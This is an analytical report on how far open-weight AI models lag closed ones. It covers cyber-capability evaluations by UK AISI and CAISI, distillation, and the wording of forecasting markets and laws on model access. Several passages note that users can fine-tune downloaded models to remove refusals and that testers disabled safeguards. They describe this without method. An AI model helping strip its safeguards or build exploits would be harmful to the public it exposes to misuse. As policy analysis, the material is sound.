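GLM-5.2 also shows how two measures of progress can differ. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reports that it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 44 for the older V4 Pro. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro scored 43.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

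For its capability tests, CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards of three closed models, including GPT-5.5. The lag between open-weight models and the closed models ordinary customers can use may therefore be shorter than the tests indicate.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before its weights came out. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber and gives no lag in months. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the leading closed models did so in 20 cases on average. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American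 models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 looked closer to the leading closed models on general scores than on ExploitBench. Raschka used general scores to put it level with GPT-5.5, 95 days behind at release. But GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report, well above Kimi K3's score in the institutes' report. Scores in the two reports aren't fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in one and 24% in the other, but that difference is much smaller than the gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5. The institutes based their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone, so it is weak evidence of the model's other cyber skills.

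In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since its July estimate of four to seven months. Mythos 5 was a restricted model, so this result measures the lag behind the best closed models AISI could test, not those the public could use.

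Users can weaken a downloaded model's safeguards, so the lag also indicates how long defenders have before similar capabilities become available without them.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to solve the same problems by trial and error, so it could shorten the lag, though none of the estimates above shows by how much.

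Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models have been catching up faster. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each "era", using different tests for each era. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025, and 4.8 months for agents, from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. The lag for agents would have been six months if they had started from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests.

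They expect distillation to help other companies catch up, but they also say these companies identify a leader's main advances and reverse-engineer its methods. Their data can't separate these causes.

Distillation can't begin until a developer has access to the stronger model's outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in Moonshot AI's app 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If Moonshot AI distilled Fable 5.1, it had less than two months to collect outputs, train on them and test the result. Any distillation probably relied at least partly on older models, and Moonshot AI must have had other ways to close the remaining gap.

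A distilled model may also copy its teacher's strengths unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. This could be because closed models often refuse to write exploits, which would leave few examples to learn from. But GLM-5.2 was closer to closed models in cyber than overall, so if its developer also used distillation, this explanation doesn't hold for every model. Moonshot AI may instead have given cyber less attention.

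Distillation could also help explain why open-weight models do better on public tests, if developers collect a stronger model's answers to questions similar to the test questions. Training on such questions without a stronger model would produce the same pattern, so test scores alone can't show that a developer used distillation.

A developer could measure the effect of distillation directly by training two copies of a model with the same computing power, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and comparing their scores. If the distilled copy scored three ECI points higher, the gain would equal about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. An open-weight developer could run this experiment but has little reason to publish the result, because closed developers' terms often forbid distillation.

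## Writing forecasting questions about available models

After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the prediction market Polymarket ruled that the company had released a Mythos model to the public, but its rival Kalshi ruled that it had not. Both followed their own rules. Polymarket counted any model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class", while Kalshi required a model called Mythos.

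A forecasting question asks how likely an event is, and its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that people with confident opinions about AI tend to express them vaguely. Nobody can refute "AIs can never reason", but a single match could refute the claim that no AI will ever beat a human at Go. Nobody can refute "Open-source AI will catch up" either, until someone defines "open-source" and "catch up".

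### Who decides the answer

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, moderators have to approve a question before anyone can make predictions, as the page for *Will OpenAI release an open-source language model* (2025) shows. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the person who wrote the question usually settles it. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Kalshi settles its own markets, while holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide ambiguous cases on Polymarket.

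An undefined word can cause an expensive dispute. At the February 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced in the halftime show, but it was unclear whether she sang. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi could not tell whether this was a "performance", so it paid 26 cents on each Yes contract and 74 cents on each No contract, the last prices before it paused trading. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, and traders disputed the ruling.

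Another dispute was about access. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's own US platform would go "live" by the end of 2025. In November the company opened it to a small group of testers. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that traders disagreed about whether this counted, and the question went to a vote. A question about an AI model can cause the same dispute if its rules don't say whether a preview counts.

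### "Released"

The Mythos questions did mention previews and had similar rules on access. Most of the difference came from their rules on names. The Polymarket rules below are from Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), an archived copy of the market, and the Kalshi rules are from Hari's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026).

| Question | Which models count | Which access counts | Result |
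|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: Mythos model by June 9 | "Mythos" in the name, or officially "Mythos-class" or similar | General public, including an open beta or open waitlist | Yes, because of Fable 5 |
| Kalshi: Mythos before June 15 | Called Mythos | Public, including an expensive subscription, but not a closed beta | No |
| Kalshi: next Mythos-class model before October 1 | Any later model in the Mythos tier, including Fable models | Same as above | Yes, because of Fable 5.1 on September 1 |
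| Kalshi: Mythos before January 1, 2027 | Called Mythos | Same as above | Still open after September 1 |

On September 1 Anthropic announced two versions of one underlying model. It sold Fable 5.1, which had extra safeguards, to ordinary subscribers and limited Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations. Traders had priced a contract on the next Mythos-class model, with a November 1 deadline, at 89 cents, which implies a probability of about 89%. After the announcement, buyers of the year-end contract on a public model called Mythos were bidding 15 cents and sellers were asking 24 cents.

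That lower price was mostly a forecast about naming. Hari's rough calculation assumes an 85% chance of another Mythos-class release by the end of the year and that one public release in four would carry the Mythos name, which gives a probability of 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%. The price was a poor guide to whether the public would get this class of model, since subscribers already had Fable 5.1. The name did matter for advanced cyber capabilities, though, because Anthropic reserved them for users of the Mythos version.

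Small changes in wording can matter too. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* omits the phrase "Mythos-class" from Polymarket's rule, which makes the rule narrower. Under that version, Fable 5 would have counted only if Anthropic or credible reports had confirmed that it was the model described in a March leak. A question can also name the wrong source. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, a page for trading Kalshi's market, lists OpenAI as the source for verifying Anthropic's release.

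Rules about release dates may also not specify how long access must last. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) resolved Yes on June 9, although Anthropic had withdrawn the model from public use by June 17. The resolution was correct under the rules, which set no minimum period of access.

The withdrawal led to new questions with their own definitions of access. One on Polymarket, preserved by Orrery, covered only restored access for US customers. Manifold's *Will Claude Fable 5 be API Pricing Only when public access returns?* separated paying by the token from having the model included in a subscription. Both distinctions were useful, but ideally the original questions would have included them, because changing rules later is risky. In April 2026, about two weeks after trading began on another Manifold (2026) market, its creator clarified that "released" meant released to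 the public. Anyone who had already bet expecting a restricted release to count would have had reason to complain.

### "Open-source" and "frontier"

In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posted a series of questions on Metaculus, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, each about a different year. Metaculus resolved the question No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. It annulled the 2026 question, so forecasts for that year don't count. Metaculus lists the series as resolved on October 21, 2025, so it probably annulled the 2026 question before January 1, 2026.

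These outcomes are weak evidence about open models because "frontier" and "open-source" each have several meanings. In an earlier copy of the question, on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, forecasters gave only a 15% chance of a Yes for 2025. Someone studying their accuracy would need to know whether they underestimated technical progress or expected a stricter reading of the two terms.

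Two Metaculus questions about GPT-4 show how to avoid half of this problem. *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be "widely available for download" before 2025. It resolved Yes on July 23, 2024, the day Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. The other asked about an "open-source LLM" with GPT-4's capabilities before 2027, and also resolved Yes. Llama 3.1 would satisfy the first wording but not a strict reading of the second, because Llama models don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

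Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a "verifiably open source" model that beat GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be set later. One trader expected the answer to depend on whether Llama counted as open source. The rules for Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* require published weights but allow commercial restrictions, so forecasters who read only the title could easily expect stricter terms.

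Even if a trusted judge settles such cases, forecasters can't reliably predict the ruling. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that open-source models would soon be "unbeatable". A Manifold market made the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the judge of whether this was decisively true at the end of 2025. In July 2025, traders were still asking what "open source" meant. The market resolved No, which was the default if the answer was unclear. Having a default is sensible, but it means that a No doesn't show that closed models were clearly better.

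Replacing "frontier" with another vague word doesn't help much. Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) required models to be "pretty good", to exclude a giant file of random numbers that someone uploads as a "model", but it didn't define "pretty good". State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicted that a major lab would release, or commit to release, a "frontier or near-frontier" open-weight model with an explicitly political justification. It excluded OpenAI's gpt-oss models but gave no score that separates "near-frontier" from the tier below.

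### "Freely accessible to anyone"

Metaculus' *When will a large language model with a context window* (2023) asks when a model with a context window of at least five million tokens will be "freely accessible to anyone". The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The central estimate from twelve forecasters was January 30, 2026.

The title could mean a free tier, a free download or both. A free tier might offer the right model but limit users to shorter texts. A download may have licence restrictions. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 and advertised a ten-million-token window. The download was free, but Meta's licence denied people in the European Union the right to use the model, so it was arguably not accessible to "anyone".

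Few people could have used a window that long on their own hardware anyway. The user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200 chips had room for only about 309,000 tokens. If "accessible" means that people can use five million tokens in practice, an advertised limit is not enough to show it. The fine print would need to specify whether a developer's stated limit counts or whether someone has to process a text of that length, and at what cost.

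### Carlini's question on the delay

One of Carlini's forecasting questions is how long open models take to match closed ones. Its rules, copied in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, avoid most disputes about access. They count a model as "open source" if people can download it, though Carlini acknowledges that "open weight" would be more exact. The delay is the time between the day the closed model first becomes available to "a broad audience (e.g., anyone in the US)" and the day the open model becomes available for download, much like the lag at release.

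Using these dates avoids the common mistakes of counting restricted previews or announcements, such as OpenAI's December 2024 presentation of o3. The choice of date can also change a question's answer. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Counting from the app's launch would give 52 days and change Manifold's "Above 2 months" option from Yes to No.

The rules are less specific about capability. They require an average score "across a diverse range of benchmarks" but don't list the benchmarks or specify who runs them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind closed models on one index and eight months behind in CAISI's tests, so its delay could fall on either side of Manifold's six-month option.

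The definition of "matched" is also reversed. Carlini asks for the earliest closed model that matched the open one, but defines a match as the open model scoring at least as high as the closed one. Read literally, the answer would be the oldest closed model that the open model equals or beats, which could be several years old. Carlini presumably meant the first closed model to score at least as high as the open one, and a judge would probably read it that way.

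"A broad audience" is also ambiguous. When GPT-6 Astra began to reach $100-a-month subscribers in September 2026, anyone in the US could in principle pay for it, but most ChatGPT users could not select it. The phrase "in 2027" is unclear too, because the question gives no specific day for measuring the delay, and the best open model could change several times that year.

Forecasters had different expectations. Manifold's 2027 market implied an average delay of 9.3 months and its 2030 market implied 21.6 months, but only a handful of people had traded in either. Carlini (2025) reviewed the original survey's answers and found respondents overconfident on every question. Some thought open models would catch up because closed ones were slowing down, while others expected the growing need for computing power to hold open models back.

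Another Manifold question, about when a model would match Claude Mythos Preview, handles capability better. It lists exact scores, such as 93.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and accepts only results on the benchmarks' official leaderboards, not a developer's own figures. If a leaderboard adds a score months after a model comes out, the question still uses the model's public release date. It also has rules for benchmarks that nobody maintains any more. Its main weakness is that a capable model wouldn't count if nobody submitted it to the leaderboards.

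### The Llama 4 Behemoth question

Meta previewed a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 but did not publish its weights at the time. Manifold's *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* (2025) has some of the most careful rules on downloads:

- The files must come from Meta's official Hugging Face page, its download portal or another official channel.
- Users may have to accept a licence first.
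- API-only access, access for partners, leaks and copies by third parties don't count.
- Any official version counts, including a compressed one.
- The date is the earliest time that a working download becomes available, in US Eastern time.

That would settle most, but not all, arguments about whether the weights had been released. If Meta required an application and rejected some people, forecasters could disagree about whether the weights were "publicly downloadable". A download that Meta removed after an hour would apparently count. The licence could also exclude people in some countries.

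The answer options have gaps too. One covers May 1 to August 31, 2026, and the next covers dates "after" September 1, so a release on September 1 fits neither. No option covers Meta never releasing the weights. Traders put 62% on the last option, but some may have meant a late release and others no release at all.

### A question with a disputed premise

The Manifold question *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* has no resolution criteria on its page. Its premise comes from *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten about a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. In the scenario, the leading companies' models are "a year or two ahead" of the best open-source ones, which Alexander said was already true.

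One trader objected that open-source AI had not been a year behind for most of 2024 or at any time in 2025. The trader matched Llama 3.1 405B to a closed model about eight months older, and DeepSeek-R1 to the closed models of September 2024, about four and a half months before its release. By these figures, the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. If that was right, the question had a false premise from the start, because open-source AI could not "remain" a year behind.

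The trader was probably right about 2025 but overstated the case for earlier years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average, but it also found that they took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Alexander later gave a different figure, writing in the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the closed frontier was about six months ahead and had been "for several years".

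Even so, a later copy of the Manifold page shows that traders gave the question a 75% chance of resolving Yes. The question has no resolution criteria, so it is unclear whether "one year" is meant literally and whether restricted models such as Mythos count. The price therefore can't be read as a 75% chance of a twelve-month gap. Some traders may have been predicting that open models would stay well behind, while others may have been predicting how the creator would rule.

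A question about the size of the gap, like Carlini's, can be written without assuming how large the gap is now. If the writer asks whether something will "remain" true, the rules should give the current value and its source so that forecasters can check the starting point.

### A checklist

The cases suggest ten things to decide before publishing a question, besides the deadline and its time zone.

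| Item | What to decide | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Access rung | Whether the public needs an app, an API or a download | The Behemoth question excluded API-only access |
| Licence | Any licence, one that allows business use, or only an open-source one | Llama 3.1 and the two GPT-4 questions |
| Price ceiling | The highest price, and whether usage charges count | Claude Pro subscribers pay extra for Fable 5.2 |
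| Countries | Where people must be able to use the model, and whether nationality matters | Polymarket's question on restored access covered US customers |
| Preview or general release | Whether waitlists, open betas and approved users count | Polymarket's launch to a few testers |
| Minimum duration | How many days in a row access must last | Fable 5's first release lasted three days |
| Test settings | The benchmark version, score, tools, effort and number of attempts | The public never got the o3 that OpenAI first announced |
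| Who may run the test | The developer, a named evaluator or anyone | The Mythos Preview question excluded developers' own scores |
| Source | Which page or dataset decides, and what happens if it disappears | A page naming OpenAI as the source on Anthropic |
| Withdrawal | Whether losing access changes the answer or restarts the count | Fable 5 was "released by" June 17 but unavailable that day |

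### Rewriting a vague question

Take the question "Will a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2 be freely available by mid-2027?" It could be about a free tier or a download, and "as good as" could refer to any test. For someone who wants to know when the public can run such a model independently, a better version would be:

> Will the public be able to download a model that matches Claude Fable 5.2 by June 30, 2027? This question resolves Yes if a developer publishes a model's complete weights in its official repository by the end of that day (UTC), and the weights stay available for at least 30 days in a row, starting no later than that day. If the developer removes the weights before the 30 days have passed, the count restarts when they return. Removing them later doesn't change the answer. Dates come from the repository's file history. Anyone in the United States and the European Union must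 be able to download the weights without paying, under a licence that lets them use the model for research. The developer may require users to accept the licence, which may restrict commercial use, but not to wait for individual approval. Preview releases can qualify, but hosted access, leaks and third-party copies don't count. The model's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index must be at least as high as Claude Fable 5.2's best score in the same data file, downloaded from Epoch AI on August 31, 2027. Only scores calculated by Epoch AI, using the benchmarks and test settings it chooses, count. A model that Epoch AI has not scored by August 31 doesn't qualify. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the platform annuls the question.

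Both scores come from one file because Epoch AI revises old scores. The two months after the deadline give Epoch AI time to test a model that comes out in late June and allow the 30 days to finish.

The rewritten question still treats scores as exact, so a model could fail by a few hundredths of a point. Allowing for statistical uncertainty would be fairer but harder for forecasters to follow. The rules also leave out the cost of hardware, so a Yes would not mean that most people could run the model at home.

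Once the terms are fixed, forecasters can use evidence about how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, 233 days before the deadline. All five open-weight models in Raschka's comparison matched a closed model within 175 days, which favours Yes. But Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index, and open-weight models have trailed by eight to ten months on private tests, so a forecast close to 100% would be hard to justify.

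### Four definitions and one release history

The effect of a definition is easiest to see when nothing else changes. Suppose a company releases an imaginary model called Heron in 2027:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1 | Forty approved organisations get access |
| March 1 | Anyone in the US can use Heron with a $200-a-month subscription |
| March 20 | The company withdraws Heron from everyone after a government order |
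| April 20 | Subscribers get it back, with no further interruptions |
| July 5 | The company publishes the weights, and anyone can download them |

Forecasters have answered the question "Will Heron be available by March 31, 2027?"

| Definition of "available" | First date that qualifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some outside organisations can use it | February 1 | Yes |
| Anyone in the US can use it, at any price | March 1 | Yes |
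| Anyone in the US can use it for at least 30 days in a row | April 20 | No |
| Anyone can download the weights | July 5 | No |

The dates are up to 154 days apart, although nobody disputes the events. Under the third definition, the first period of access is too short, at 19 days. The second starts on April 20, but nobody can confirm that it qualifies until May 19, its 30th day.

The definition also affects how accurate a forecaster appears. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave Heron an 80% chance would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 under the first two definitions and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 under the other two.

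If the question had asked whether Heron would be available *on* March 31, the answer would have been No under all four definitions, because nobody outside the company could use the model that day.

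## Writing laws and policies that depend on access

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its licence would probably disqualify Moonshot AI from the exemptions EU law gives providers of open-source models. A 2023 US presidential order would have counted the model's weights as "widely available". China's draft export controls would not apply to the published weights. A law that depends on whether a model is "open" or "available" therefore has to define the term as carefully as a forecasting question does.

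### The EU AI Act's relief for open-source models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose AI models from some of its duties if they meet two conditions. They must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these words. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

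A provider that qualifies for the relief is exempt from only three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing weights reveals little about the training data.

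#### Licences

The relief doesn't apply if the licence leaves out any of the four rights. The European Commission's guidelines list terms that would disqualify a licence, including a ban on commercial use, extra conditions for products with many users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence fails because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. Willison notes that the company's materials consistently call the model "open weight", not "open source". Llama 4's licence fails because of its 700-million-user rule. Kimi K2's would probably pass, since its only extra term requires the largest products to display the model's name, and the guidelines allow terms that ensure attribution.

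A model can be open source under EU law but not under the Open Source AI Definition, because the EU's test is easier to pass in two ways. It doesn't require the training code or a detailed description of the training data. It also lets a licence include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public, while the definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

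#### Payment

A provider also loses the relief if it charges for access to the model. The Commission's examples include charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free, requiring users to buy a support contract, and offering the model only on the provider's own website if users have to pay or see paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security.

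Optional paid services are allowed if people can still get and use the model for free. Moonshot AI's API charges would not disqualify Kimi K3, because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

#### Systemic risk

None of this relief applies to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in this category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Whatever the licence, providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

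Kimi K3 has very probably crossed the threshold. A common approximation for training compute is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens*

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and is unlikely to have used fewer for Kimi K3. If Kimi K3's training did reach 10^25 operations, changing its licence to MIT would not change the company's duties.

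People who modify a downloaded model rarely take on the provider's duties, because ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the European Commission's threshold. As a guide, the Commission considers them providers of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and they can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

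#### Free and internal models

The Act applies to a model supplied in the course of business "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a free chatbot counts. According to the Commission, the Act also applies to a model that a company uses only internally if the model is essential for providing a service to others. A database might correctly list such a model as unreleased even though EU law treats it as on the market.

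### "Widely available model weights" in US policy

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked for a report on powerful models whose weights are widely available, "such as when they are publicly posted on the Internet". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to decide what "widely" meant. In its February 2024 request for comments, the NTIA asked whether the threshold should be 10,000 entities, a million, or open publication.

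NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but left open the possibility of future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report in January 2025, but the order's phrase "widely available model weights" is still a useful example. Whether a model fits that description depends on who has the weights, regardless of price or licence terms. The phrase would also cover a leaked model once enough people had copies, whereas a rule about models that a developer "releases" might not.

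A US export rule from January 2025 made a similar distinction. It would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. The government abandoned the rule in May 2025.

#### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that selects models by capability instead of access. It tells agencies to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model" using classified tests of cyber capability. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for the tests.

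Under President Trump's executive order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead places the 30 days before the broader release. This difference matters if partners get a model weeks before the public does. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that the section must not be "construed to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

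A threshold based on cyber capability could cover open-weight models as well as closed ones, because an open-weight model could be just as capable. But the framework reviews certain closed models and reportedly hasn't covered open-source ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell from a model's public scores whether it qualifies.

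The order's sequence of government, partners and then the public also suits hosted models better. The developer of a hosted model can widen access in steps and stop if the government finds a problem, while a developer publishing weights can do this only until the day of publication. Following the sequence until then can still be worthwhile. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after its hosted launch and four days before its weights came out.

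### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that it prohibits or restricts. The commerce ministry's explanation, published by Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The draft therefore treats several kinds of access differently:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
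|---|---|
| Nothing new; the technology is already public through an open release or a paper | Outside the controls |
| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Offers it to foreigners through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
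| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence still involves paperwork, but the ministry describes the process as "即报即出", roughly "cleared on filing". The draft would prohibit the export of some technologies, including models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law, and AI that generates malicious code.

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, mentions three numerical tests: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than two trillion parameters, and capability among the top ten in the world. It doesn't explain whether a model has to meet one of them or all three. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was probably in the top ten, since Mozilla found open-weight models in fifth to eighth place on September 1. But by the approximation above,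 it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 operations. If a model has to meet all three tests, Kimi K3 may not be restricted technology.

Its weights came out in July, so the draft would not affect them either way. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on November 4, is a harder case. Until the final rules take effect, companies have to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, according to the commerce ministry's published answers. Moonshot would therefore have had to register before publishing the weights if the model contained any of those technologies.

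Registration doesn't seem to have stopped releases. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released technology as open source and licensed it abroad, all within six days of the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but anyone can check whether the releases happened. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models.

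The policy could still become stricter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The public could comment on the draft until November 15.

### Two models under four rules

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with a restrictive licence. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI gave to free ChatGPT users in October 2026, is a closed model with a free tier. The table shows how each rule would apply to them.

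| Rule | What decides | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU open-source relief | Licence, payment, public weights and systemic risk | No relief, because of the licence and probably systemic risk | No relief, because the weights are not public |
| "Widely available" weights (US, 2023–2025) | Who can get the weights | Included | Not included |
| US framework of June 2026 | Cyber capability, by a classified threshold | Reportedly outside, as an open-weight model | Covered only if it passes the threshold |
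| China's draft controls | Whether restricted technology leaves China | Outside, because the weights are already public | Outside, as an American model |

Only the old US phrase clearly separates the two models by access. The EU denies relief to both, but for different reasons. China's draft excludes both, and would also exclude a Chinese company's free chatbot because the draft does not count hosted access. Luna's free tier does not change any of the four results.

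#### Choosing a definition that fits the purpose

A rule meant to reward transparency should be based on the licence and on what the developer has disclosed. For a rule about misuse, the test should be whether criminals can get the weights, because they can ignore the licence. For a rule about dependence on one supplier, the test should be whether customers could keep using the model if the supplier cut them off.

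Suppose a government wants to test powerful models before anyone can download them. "Developers must submit open-source models for testing" would miss Kimi K3, which isn't open source. A better rule would be:

> A developer must give the national testing institute access to a model at least 30 days before publishing its complete weights, if the model scores at least [X] on [a named test] under the settings in the annex. "Publishing" means letting members of the public download the weights, whatever the licence or price, and whether or not they must accept terms or prove their identity. Offering hosted access or giving copies to approved organisations doesn't count as publishing. A modified version counts as a new model if the modification used more than [Y] computing operations or raised the test score by more than [Z] points.

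Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the hosted service, so under this rule it would have had to wait longer to publish them. A developer could offer hosted access during the 30 days, so customers wouldn't have to wait to use the model. The rule wouldn't stop a foreign developer with no business in the country, and a model could be dangerous in a field that the named test doesn't cover.

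### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide by turning off its own service. If Moonshot AI deleted Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, people with copies could keep running the model and share it elsewhere.

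The developer also can't see who uses the model, block an abusive user or add a filter. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A user can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and pass the altered copy to thousands of others. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

Few people can run the largest models themselves, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Hosting companies can also monitor and ban their own customers. These limits on misuse weaken as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

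Testing before release matters more as a result, but it can't give complete assurance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If a developer misses a danger, it can add a safeguard later to a closed model, but with open weights it can do so only for future models.

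Developers often ask instead how much danger a release adds beyond what people can already do, which researchers call its marginal risk. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b, so the release added little on that test. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but small increases in danger can add up to a large one over many releases, and developers cannot recall weights they have published.

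### The lag as preparation time

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. In AISI's tests, the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The argument depends on future lags being similar, on defenders having access to the closed models, and on their time to prepare starting when a closed model comes out.

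#### Whether the lag stays the same

AISI cautioned that its July estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The estimate has held up so far, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 about five months later, but that is only one result from one kind of test.

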